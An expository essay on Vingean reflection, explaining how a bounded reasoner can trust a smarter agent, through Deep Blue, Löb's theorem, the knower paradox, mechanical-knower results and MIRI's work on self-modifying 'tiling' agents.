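# Vingean reflection: how a limited reasoner can reason about an ideally rational one

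## Reasoning about a mind that reasons better than one's own

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent that thinks better than the reasoner does, when the reasoner cannot predict what that agent will think or do. The better thinker may be another person, a machine, or the reasoner after another hour on the problem. The subject is part of logic, epistemology and decision theory, and is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. People often have good reason to trust thinkers whose reasoning they could not reproduce. The usual mathematical models of a rational agent cannot represent such reasons, and most work on the subject tries to develop models that can.

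The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov themselves. If one of them could have predicted every move Deep Blue would make, that programmer could have won the match by playing those moves. So by building a machine that played better than they did, the programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves. But they had written the procedure it followed, which searched through possible continuations, scored the resulting positions and picked the move with the best prospects. They therefore had good reason to expect that whatever move it chose would tend towards a win.

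The example illustrates Vinge's principle, which holds that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's every action would already be as smart as that agent. A less intelligent reasoner must therefore judge the agent on abstract grounds. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, which has fewer than six thousand reachable positions. Anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and no greater intelligence can improve on that. The principle also allows a weaker reasoner to predict some of a smarter agent's actions, as when an amateur foresees a grandmaster's forced recapture.

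A reader of the Arbital entry correctly objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by running its program with pencil and paper. The 1996 version examined between 50 and 100 million positions a second. At the higher rate, it would examine 18 billion positions in three minutes, and a person who checked one position every second without sleeping would need about 570 years to find the move. The objection shows that the principle is about limits of time and memory, and does not apply to a reasoner without them. A *bounded reasoner* has such limits, and has therefore not drawn all the consequences of what it believes.

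How much can a bounded reasoner know about play it cannot predict? Chess ratings give a figure. Under the formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by D points has an expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For D = 400 this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player is expected to score about 91 points over a hundred games. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses only the two ratings, so someone who had never learned the rules of chess could apply it as well as a grandmaster. As the lead grows, the result becomes more certain, while the weaker player's chance of guessing the stronger player's moves presumably shrinks. But ratings are based on past games, and an agent that nobody has built yet has none. Deep Blue's programmers could base their expectations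 on knowledge of its design instead, and much of the theory is about how much such knowledge can justify.

Suppose an amateur playing against Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before every turn. A second machine picks its moves at random, using the amateur's probabilities as the odds. The amateur assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random machine. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the amateur gave a 1% chance, the amateur should conclude that its search found something good there, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably a blunder.

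By the ordinary rules of probability these beliefs contradict each other. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁).

If every factor is the same for both machines, so is the probability of each complete game, and therefore of a win. The amateur avoids the contradiction only because nobody can multiply out the tree of possible games. The amateur is right to keep both beliefs about the results, because giving up either one just to restore consistency would make the forecasts worse.

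### From a rejected story to a research problem

Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. After an early story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, Vinge tried something close to the obvious sequel, about an amplified human. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors can give a character a better memory or quicker reactions than their own, but they have to come up with the character's ideas themselves.

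Vinge later turned the remark into a thesis about history. In an interview with Lightspeed, *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling a conference panel in 1982 that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He said that Mark Twain, brought to the present, would understand it in a day or two, but that nobody could explain the present to a goldfish. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described science-fiction writers as the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He got around this problem in his novels by inventing a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is impossible.

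The logicians who took up the idea kept only part of it. Under their principle, a weaker mind cannot work out a better mind's particular thoughts and actions, but how much it can establish about their results is left open. A goldfish understands nothing of human affairs, but an amateur playing Deep Blue understands quite a lot about the game, including who will win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named Vinge's principle in 2013, in a paper on agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. The original agent is the parent, and the resulting agent is its *successor*. In this line of work, the principle became a rule about how the mathematics is written. A successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action" or "there is an action". The parent may therefore base its approval on "every action my successor takes will be one it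 has shown to be safe", but not on "my successor will take action 17".

The phrase "Vingean reflection" comes from Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California. They used it in a 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and in January 2015 they wrote a separate report on it, which MIRI announced in *New report*. They worried that if an AI system becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, the outcome depends on how well the original system reasoned about the rewriting. They noted that engineers might use existing techniques to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general who runs a whole war is a different problem, they argued, because a general's value lies in strategies that nobody thought of beforehand.

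The problem also arises when one person relies on their own future thinking. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot list the thoughts that will follow, but trusts that they will be directed at winning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the individual steps to a future self. They want an agent to be able to trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what that self will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) continues work on the question by studying when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

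### Why the standard model cannot express the situation

Expected utility is the standard model of rational choice. An agent has a probability P(s) for each state s the world might be in, and a utility U(a, s) for the outcome of each action a in each state. It chooses an action for which the sum

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

is as large as possible. An agent that always does this, with probabilities that obey the usual laws, is the most familiar kind of *ideal reasoner*, one whose beliefs or choices meet a stated standard of perfect rationality.

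Under the usual laws of probability, an agent must give probability 1 to every logical truth and cannot be more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. An agent that meets these requirements is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a sealed box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated contraption of levers and ramps. A ball goes in at the top and leaves by one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, an agent can be unsure which machine is in the box, but if it knows exactly which machine it is, it must also know where the ball will come out, whereas a person could study the full blueprint for a week and still be unsure.

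This makes the standard model unsuitable for reasoning about better reasoners, as two versions of a simple bet show. A hundred pounds is in either a red envelope or a blue one, and a friend will choose an envelope for you. In the first version, a coin toss decided which envelope got the money, and your friend saw the result but you didn't. You should assign probability ½ to your friend choosing red and probability 1 to getting the hundred pounds. The standard model can handle this combination of an unpredictable action and a certain result.

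In the second version, the money is in the red envelope if the ten-billionth decimal digit of π is even, and in the blue one if it is odd. The friend has used a computer to work out the digit. The two bets feel the same to an ordinary person, but they are entirely different in the standard model because the digit follows from the definition of π. An omniscient agent already knows the digit and which envelope the friend will take, so it does not need the friend. The model can represent someone who has observed more, but not someone whose only advantage is having done more reasoning.

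An omniscient agent can predict the action of another agent that it knows will act optimally, provided it also knows the other's probabilities, utilities and available actions. It can calculate which action has the highest expected utility. If the other agent will make observations before acting, the first may not know which action the other will take, but it can list what the other will do after each possible observation. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "my future actions are rational" becomes another way of stating "my future self will follow this particular policy, which I can predict". The only exception is when two actions tie for the highest expected utility, because optimality does not determine which one the agent takes, though the choice makes no difference by that agent's own standard.

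Backward induction, the textbook method for planning over several steps, starts from the last decision, finds the best action in every situation that could arise there, and works back to the present. *Vingean reflection open problems* (2015), a note by Abram Demski from a MIRI workshop, points out that such a planner must settle its response to every contingency at time t + 1 before it can choose anything at time t. With thirty options at each of ten steps, there are about 590 trillion sequences of actions. The note defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action now without having fully planned its later ones, which is true of every real agent. A parent that could run backward induction through its successor's decisions would, as Soares and Fallenstein observe, already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be any smarter.

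The standard model's idealisation removes the difference between the two agents that a theory of Vingean reflection has to describe. For many other purposes, it is fair to defend the model as an ideal that real agents approximate rather than a description of them. Physicists similarly leave out friction when they study falling bodies, though not when they study brakes.

The envelope example also shows the difference between three questions that are easy to confuse: what the better reasoner knows, what it will do, and how well it will do. In the second bet, you know that your friend knows the digit, though you don't know it yourself. You can't tell which envelope your friend will pick, but you can be sure of the hundred pounds. In other cases, you can answer different questions. A poker player may be certain that an opponent has seen all the cards and still not know whether the opponent will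 bluff. A patient may know exactly what a doctor will prescribe without knowing why. How well the better reasoner will do also depends on whose standard is used. Deep Blue's skill was good for its programmers and bad for Kasparov, who had just as much reason as they did to expect it to play to win.

### How a formal theory can refer to its own sentences

A replacement for the standard model has to let an agent know something general about a body of reasoning without knowing every conclusion in it. Formal proof allows this, because a mathematician can show that all the theorems of a system share a property without listing them. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that reason by proof, although MIRI acknowledges in its abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Even the proposals that use probability instead of proof run into difficulties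 that logicians first found when studying formal proof, so the basic tools are worth setting out.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A simple program can check a proof. Our example theory, T, is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Logicians write "T proves φ" when the sentence φ is the last line of some proof in T.

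Arithmetic is about numbers, so in 1931 Kurt Gödel used numbers to represent sentences, a method called *coding*. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, and using these as exponents of successive primes gives the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the sentence from 90. Proofs, which are lists of sentences, get code numbers in the same way. The usual notation for the code of a sentence φ is ⌜φ⌝.

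Whether a given list of sentences is a proof of φ is now an arithmetical question about two numbers, like whether one divides the other. So the language of arithmetic contains a formula Prov(n) that is true exactly when some number codes a proof in T of the sentence with code n. This is the *provability predicate*, and □φ is short for Prov(⌜φ⌝). If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because checking a given proof takes only elementary arithmetic.

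The last tool is the *diagonal lemma*, which produces sentences that refer to themselves. For any formula F(x) about numbers there is a sentence D such that

T proves: D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

D holds exactly when D's own code has the property F. To construct D, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the number n. A program can compute sub, so arithmetic can express it. Now let G(x) be the formula F(sub(x)), let g be the code of G(x), and let D be the sentence G(g). By definition, D is F(sub(g)). Since g is the code of G(x), sub(g) is the code of G(g), which is D. So D is equivalent to F(⌜D⌝). Programmers use much the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

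Different choices of F give different results, many of them unwelcome. If F is "is not known", the construction leads to the knower paradox. If F is "is not provable in T", it gives Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, by checking the proof, and ¬□G, from the equivalence. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability in T.

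A theory T can be reliable in two senses. It is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, which for arithmetic means not proving 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses this in T's own language. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent T therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

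Soundness is harder to express than consistency. The natural formulation, "every sentence that T proves is true", needs a formula that picks out the true sentences, and the diagonal lemma rules one out: with "is not true" for F, D would be true exactly when it was not. Logicians make do with the *soundness schema*, a collection of claims with one member for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ.

The reflection schema for a theory T contains, for each sentence φ, the claim that if φ is provable in T, then φ. Take φ to be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the claim holds in that case only if T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the whole schema.

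A parent that reasons by proof would want exactly these claims. Soares and Fallenstein describe the natural argument that the successor reasons much as the parent does, the parent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is sound too. Let φ be "this action is safe". If the parent knows only that its successor will have found a proof of φ in T, it has □φ, and it needs the corresponding instance of the schema to infer φ. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove that instance only if it can already prove φ.

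## Can an ideal knower describe itself without contradiction?

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague found that the principle "if I know it, it is true" leads to a contradiction once the knower can apply it to itself. Their result is about knowledge, whereas Löb's theorem is about provability in one fixed theory T. A defender of ideal reasoners could reply to Löb's theorem that provability in T is a poor model of knowledge, because a theory may prove falsehoods and nobody can know a falsehood. By that argument, an ideal knower should be entitled to Kaplan and Montague's principle, even though a theorem-prover cannot assume the matching principle about its own proofs.

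### The knower paradox

Kaplan and Montague arrived at the knower paradox through a puzzle about a school test. A teacher announces a test for the coming week, on a day the students will not know in advance. Kaplan and Montague treated the announcement as a sentence about itself: either the test is on Monday and the students do not know this beforehand, or the same goes for Wednesday, or for Friday, or the students know this announcement to be false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, they then reduced the number of possible days to zero, which leaves "This sentence is known to be false". It cannot be true, because if it were, someone would know it to be false, and so it would be false. But anyone who follows that argument now knows the sentence to be false, which makes it true.

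Later commentators moved the negation and got a simpler version, "No one knows this very sentence". To make it precise, take Peano arithmetic and add a predicate K(n), meaning that the agent knows the sentence with code n. Then add two assumptions:

- *Factivity*: K(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ. The agent knows only truths.
- *Necessitation*: if the theory proves φ, it also proves K(⌜φ⌝). The agent knows whatever the theory proves.

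The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence δ for which the theory proves δ ↔ ¬K(⌜δ⌝). The contradiction takes six lines:

1. K(⌜δ⌝) → δ, by factivity.
2. δ → ¬K(⌜δ⌝), by the construction of δ.
3. K(⌜δ⌝) → ¬K(⌜δ⌝), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(⌜δ⌝), because a claim that implies its own negation is false.
5. δ, from line 4 and the construction of δ.
6. K(⌜δ⌝), by necessitation from line 5.

No consistent theory extends Peano arithmetic with both of the assumptions in lines 4 and 6. This is Montague's 1963 theorem, as stated in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023).

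Gödel's sentence G leads to no such contradiction, because the argument that G is true takes place outside T. The corresponding argument about the ideal knower takes place inside the theory that describes it, since factivity is part of that theory and necessitation turns every conclusion drawn using factivity into something the agent knows.

Kaplan and Montague derived the contradiction without the general rule of necessitation. They assumed factivity, the agent's knowledge of each instance of factivity, and a closure condition: if Peano arithmetic proves φ → ψ and the agent knows φ, then the agent knows ψ. Necessitation may seem doubtful because a proof does not always give knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a student who correctly guesses that a step in a proof is valid, and so proves the theorem without knowing it. This example doesn't apply to an ideal knower, who doesn't guess.

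Their sentence κ is equivalent to the statement that the agent knows ¬κ, so κ ↔ K(⌜¬κ⌝). Let F be the instance of factivity K(⌜¬κ⌝) → ¬κ. If F holds, then κ is false, since κ would give K(⌜¬κ⌝) and F would then give ¬κ. This argument uses only arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves F → ¬κ. The agent knows F, so by closure it knows ¬κ. That makes κ true, but F makes it false. The contradiction arises even if F is the only sentence the agent knows about its own reliability.

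### Ways out and what they cost

These theorems show that certain assumptions cannot all hold together, not that ideal knowledge is impossible. Logicians have tried dropping nearly every one of these assumptions.

One old remedy is to split knowledge into levels. A series of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂, … replaces K, and the axioms for each predicate apply only to sentences that contain neither that predicate nor any higher one. The troublesome sentence for K₁ contains K₁, so factivity at level 1 does not apply to it, and line 1 of the derivation is missing. An agent can know at level 2 that its level-1 knowledge is true, but it can never make a claim about all of its knowledge at once, because no sentence in the language covers every level. If a parent can vouch only for a successor whose knowledge sits at a lower level, each generation has to start lower than the one before. Proof-based agents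 have the same problem.

Another remedy is to treat knowledge as an operator, K, instead of a predicate. An operator attaches directly to a sentence to make a new one, as "not" does, without using code numbers. The diagonal lemma works on formulas about numbers, so it does not yield a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence" when K is an operator. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), Grim quotes Montague's verdict that if necessity is a predicate of sentences, "virtually all of modal logic" must be given up, whereas operators cause no trouble.

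The price is that the agent can no longer generalise about sentences. "Everything I know is true" needs a variable that ranges over sentences, and an operator has no place for one. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, treats K as an operator for this reason and has to add a truth predicate in order to say that there is a truth the agent does not know. For Vingean reflection the loss is smaller than it sounds. A parent mostly wants to generalise about actions, and an operator allows that:

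∀a (the successor takes a → K(a is safe)).

The parent can combine this with ∀a (K(a is safe) → a is safe) to conclude that everything the successor does will be safe. Neither formula quantifies over sentences.

But operators avoid the paradox only while the language has limited expressive power. Grim added variables that range over sentences, used sentences instead of numbers as codes, and added a way to express the substitution on which the diagonal lemma depends. The lemma then holds for operators, and the knower paradox returns. Other logicians had already built predicates weak enough to escape it. Grim concludes that expressive power matters here rather than grammatical form, which seems right. The operator treatment works by limiting what an agent can say about itself, much as levels do. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* also defends predicates, arguing that the theorem excludes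 them only with a further, non-trivial assumption. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers have neglected them without good reason.

Gorbow keeps a single knowledge predicate and keeps necessitation, but states factivity as the axiom K(s) → T(s) for all sentences s, where T is a truth predicate. The theory can now derive T(⌜δ⌝) from K(⌜δ⌝), but it can go from T(⌜δ⌝) to δ only once it has proved T(⌜δ⌝) outright, not while T(⌜δ⌝) is only a supposition, so line 1 fails again. Gorbow's agent can thus affirm in one sentence that everything it knows is true. However, the underlying theory of truth, due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, is ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves for each of 0, 1, 2, … separately that the number has a certain property, and also proves that some number lacks it. The theory as a whole therefore cannot be true of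 the ordinary whole numbers, although this is not an outright contradiction.

Another response is to reject closure, the principle that people know what follows from their knowledge. Maitzen (1998), in *The knower paradox and epistemic closure*, says the paradox refutes even the most widely accepted versions of this principle. That may well be right about people, and a bounded reasoner violates closure all the time. But closure is what made the ideal knower ideal, so rejecting it does not rescue that knower.

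The remaining option, and the most interesting one for an agent that has to rely on itself, is for everything the agent knows to be true without the agent knowing this. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) points out that dropping K(Kφ → φ) while keeping Kφ → φ is enough to restore consistency. In the Kaplan and Montague argument, F would still be true, but the agent would not know it, so the argument could not apply closure to it. This option also requires dropping necessitation, which would turn the axiom of factivity into knowledge of factivity. The standard semantics, which interprets knowledge as truth in every world the agent considers possible, must be dropped too, because necessitation always holds in it.

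This creates a practical problem for a theory of self-trust. Suppose such an agent is certain that by morning it will know whether a bridge design is safe. Others can reason that whatever the agent knows in the morning will be true. The agent lacks that premise, so it has no general justification for relying on its later knowledge to judge the bridge.

### Machines that know what they are

William Reinhardt asked what happens if the knower is a machine. A *mechanical knower* is an agent whose knowledge some computer program could list, given unlimited time. If all programs are numbered, W_e is the set of things that program number e lists, and e is the program's code. Reinhardt worked in *epistemic arithmetic*, which adds a knowledge operator K to Peano arithmetic. Its agent knows all logical truths, knows whatever follows from its knowledge, knows only truths, and knows that it knows what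 it knows. It also knows all these axioms, including that it knows only truths.

Koellner sets out three claims that such an agent's situation might satisfy, in order of strength:

- ∃e (K = W_e): some program lists exactly what the agent knows.
- K ∃e (K = W_e): the agent knows that some program does.
- ∃e K (K = W_e): there is a particular program of which the agent knows this.

Reinhardt showed that the last claim contradicts epistemic arithmetic. In *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* (1985), he proved that a weaker version is consistent and conjectured that a stronger one, the middle claim, is too. The middle claim says, in effect, "I know that I am a machine, though not which one". Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*.

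A short argument shows why it matters whether the agent knows which program it is. Some programs list their own number and others never do. Consider all the numbers x for which the agent knows that program x never lists its own number, that is, x ∉ W_x. The agent is mechanical, so some program lists exactly these numbers. Call that program e. Then for every x,

K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e.

Now let x be e. If e were in W_e, the agent would know that e is not in W_e, and since it knows only truths, e would not be in W_e. So e is not in W_e, and by the equivalence, the agent does not know this.

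An agent that knows only that there is *some* such e can follow the whole argument without contradiction. It learns that there is a truth of the form "program e never lists its own number" that it does not know, but not which one. If it knows the value of e, the same argument gives it the particular truth e ∉ W_e, so it knows something it has just proved it doesn't know. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) reaches the same result through the diagonal lemma. An agent that knows its own code can replace "I know φ" with an arithmetical statement about the code number of φ. This gives it back a knowledge predicate, so treating knowledge as an operator no longer protects it from contradiction.

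Carlson's consistency proof is much harder, because the agent's knowledge includes a claim that this same knowledge is true, and checking the claim looks circular. Carlson avoided the circle by attaching a stage to each use of K, so that knowledge at one stage refers only to knowledge at earlier stages. The stages are *ordinals*, numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. Carlson then showed that any proof using late stages can be compressed into earlier ones, so the labels make no difference and can be erased. The levels that seemed to severely restrict an agent's language therefore appear only in the logician's proof, and the agent never has to mention them.

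These results settled part of an older argument about minds. The philosopher John Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can match human mathematical ability. Koellner replies that the theorems exclude only the last of the three claims, that we can know of a particular machine that it matches us. Gödel had already made this point in conversations that Hao Wang recorded. He thought it highly unlikely that a theorem-proving computer could be equivalent to mathematical intuition, but he allowed that one might be. In that case, he said, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly.

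*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) shows that the second of Gödel's alternatives is also possible by constructing an example. For each number n, the paper defines a theory containing arithmetic, the usual principles of knowledge except factivity, and the claim that program n lists exactly what the agent knows. That claim is false for most values of n, but a program can compute from n the code of a program that lists all the consequences of theory n. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which plays the same part for programs as the diagonal lemma does for sentences, there is some n for which the resulting program lists exactly what program n lists. The claim about the code is true for that n, so an agent that knows just the consequences of theory n knows its own code exactly. Everything this agent knows is true, but it does not know that all its knowledge is true.

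A truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, or it can know exactly which machine it is, but it cannot know both. A software agent that can read its own source code seems to know which machine it is, in which case it cannot also know that it is truthful.

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extended this to families of theories, which can be thought of as agents that know things about one another. Each member can know the exact codes of all members, including itself, provided the only members it knows to be truthful are those below it in some ranking. In another version, each member knows that it and those below it are truthful, but it knows exact codes only for those below it. For the rest, including itself, it knows only that they have codes. If the agents know some elementary facts about ordinals, the ranking must not contain an infinite descent.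 Alexander drew a conclusion about self-improving machines from this, since a machine that builds a successor, which builds another, and so on forever, would seem to need such a descent.

### Ranking knowers by the ordinals they know

The ordinals begin 0, 1, 2, … and continue with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω · 2, …, ω² and beyond. There is no largest ordinal, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. If everything a program prints is itself the name of an ordinal, the program names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. So a program that prints only the do-nothing program names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end names ω. Naming much larger ordinals requires repeatedly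 spotting the pattern in one's earlier methods and going beyond it, which is why Alexander thinks the task has something to do with intelligence.

An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose name the agent recognises as the name of an ordinal. An agent that recognised names for 0, 1 and 2 and no others would have rank 3, and one that recognised names for all the finite numbers and nothing more would have rank ω. Alexander compares the measure to IQ, which also imposes a single order, although intelligence probably doesn't have one.

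Agent A *totally endorses* agent B if A knows that B is truthful and, for every property that the language can express, A knows the code of a program that lists exactly the things B knows to have it. Alexander's theorem is that A then has a higher rank than B. The agents need to know only one fact about ordinals, that a program which prints nothing but names is itself a name. The proof is short:

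1. A knows the code n of a program that lists exactly the names B recognises.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything on this list really is a name.
3. A therefore knows that program n is a name.
4. Program n names the smallest ordinal above all those B recognises, and that ordinal is B's rank.
5. A recognises a name for B's rank, so A's own rank is higher.

If B recognises names for exactly the finite numbers, for example, A can write a program that lists them all. That program names ω, so A's rank is at least ω + 1. Therefore, no agent totally endorses itself, because it would have to rank above itself. Nor can there be an infinite sequence of agents that each totally endorse the next, because their ranks would decrease forever, which ordinals cannot do. This last result is stated without ranks, so it holds even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence.

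### Does this count against an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a more intelligent one, which designs a still more intelligent one, and so on. Alexander argues that a designer presumably knows the code of what it designs. If it wants its creation to be highly intelligent, it will also make sure that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods. So the designer knows the creation's code and truthfulness, totally endorses it, and outranks it. Alexander claims only that an explosion is "at least not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI.

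The weak step is the one about truthfulness, because a machine can build a truthful machine without knowing that it is truthful. Alexander's own machine of 2013 can be used to show this. Let M be that machine with the vocabulary of ordinals added. Since M knows its own code, it can write a program n that lists exactly the names M recognises. M is truthful, so these really are names, and n names M's own rank. M cannot know that n is a name, or it would outrank itself. But it can still build a second machine that has all of M's knowledge plus the axiom "n is a name". The axiom is true, so the new machine is truthful, and it outranks M because it recognises a name for M's rank. M therefore knows its creation's code perfectly, yet the creation is more intelligent than M by Alexander's measure.

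M would be taking a risk, because it has no proof that the extra axiom is true. If M's own knowledge contained an error about names, the new machine would inherit the error and build on it. But M could have other grounds for confidence, such as a long record without a mistake. The theorem applies only to designers that insist on knowing that their successor's mathematics is sound, and it shows that they can build only machines that rank below themselves.

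Some other kinds of weaker trust also escape the result, but not all do. Alexander notes that the proof still works if the designer does not know that it is itself truthful and trusts its creation only about which programs name ordinals, so doubts about the creation's reliability on other subjects make no difference. The result changes if the language leaves out ordinals. Alexander (2020) proved that there are then infinite descending families in which each member knows the exact code of every other member and knows that every member below it is truthful. The proof is indirect and does not produce such a family. It shows that if none existed, one could define the rankings without infinite descent in terms too simple to define them. If a designer trusted its creation completely about arithmetic but could not talk about ordinals, the line of successive creations would not necessarily end.

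A designer may also be very confident, without knowing, that its creation is right about every name. If the designer gives this a probability of 99%, it should give at least 99% to the program in step 3 being a name. Alexander's ranking counts only knowledge, so it does not count this confidence. Whether an agent can hold consistent probabilities about its own probabilities is a separate problem.

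Someone who writes a theorem-prover from scratch knows its code in the required sense. A machine that learns is a harder case, because what it knows depends partly on what it has observed since its creation. Alexander answers that at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the designer what they were. But this compares the creation with a designer that has all the creation's evidence, which the actual designer lacks. Suppose the creation has learned a fact about large ordinals from a mathematics professor. The designer may know nothing of this and rank lower. Even if someone passes on the professor's words, the designer has to know that the professor is reliable before it can endorse the creation's use of them.

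Alexander also points out a different kind of gap. Two designers could each write half of a machine and keep their half secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the machine might outrank them both. But if they pooled their knowledge and could establish that the machine was truthful, the theorem would apply to them as a single knower, and the machine would no longer outrank them.

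Even where total endorsement holds, the conclusion rules out only an endless succession of machine generations. It doesn't limit how many generations there could be, and an explosion would need only finitely many. Similarly, a descending sequence of ordinals that starts at ω must end, but its second member can be a million or a trillion, and the descent can then take that many steps.

The ranking also ignores time. Alexander's agents sit in isolation for all eternity and list everything they know, and the theorem compares the completed lists. By that standard, Deep Blue has no advantage over a person running its program with pencil and paper. A successor that reached the same theorems a million times faster than its designer would be the better reasoner in practice but would rank no higher.

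## Trust based on proof, and how Löb's theorem limits it

In the simplest formalism, a machine that acts only on what it can prove cannot approve replacing itself with a copy that searches for proofs a thousand times faster. The decision seems easy, because the copy would use the same axioms and rules, so its conclusions would be exactly as reliable as the original's. But the machine would first have to prove something about its own theory that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

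Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent design *tiles* if agents with that design have no motive to change themselves or to build successors of a different kind, so the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for designs that tile among agents that reason by formal proof.

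### The case for agents that act only on proof

Proof is the best understood form of abstract reasoning. A programmer can prove that a chess program will only make legal moves, without foreseeing what those moves will be. In the same way, a parent can read its successor's program and use a single proof to establish something about every action the successor might take, as Vinge's principle requires.

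Yudkowsky gave a further reason to rely on proof in the post that announced the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Independent risks of disaster add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the goals have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving a thousand rewrites. Statistical testing leaves such a risk at every step, but a chain of proofs does not, because if the axioms are true then so is every conclusion, however long the chain.

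This argument covers only what the axioms describe. A proof about a program does not protect against a faulty memory chip. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent has to assume its memory is reliable before it can learn even simple correlations, and that proof-based agents must still start from prior probabilities about their environment. Yudkowsky proposed proof only for certain kinds of rewriting at certain stages of development, when the changes happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

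Fallenstein and Soares make a similar concession in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They think formal logic is a bad tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for source code. They expect self-improving systems to use some form of it whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a later version's code. Hibbard is more doubtful, because AI's recent successes came after researchers turned from logic to statistical learning.

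Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who could not give it would be confused about chess and have no hope of writing a practical chess program. He admitted that nobody could be certain the comparison holds. One known difference from realistic agents is that a proof stays valid whatever else one learns, while new evidence can lower a probability, so results about proof do not carry over directly to agents that weigh evidence.

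A reader of the post asked why this model deserved more attention than ten billion others. The reader suggested that a self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring weights. Yudkowsky answered that research on a hard question has to begin with some precise model, and that listing five important properties the model lacks would be progress. He also allowed that the difficulty might turn out to be shallow, and that people able to build such an AI might resolve it as a side effect of other work. His answer is a good defence of starting with proof, but it gives no reason to expect the same trouble in agents that do not use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares offer some evidence that such agents could have similar trouble, since a system designed to use probabilities instead ran into a closely related paradox.

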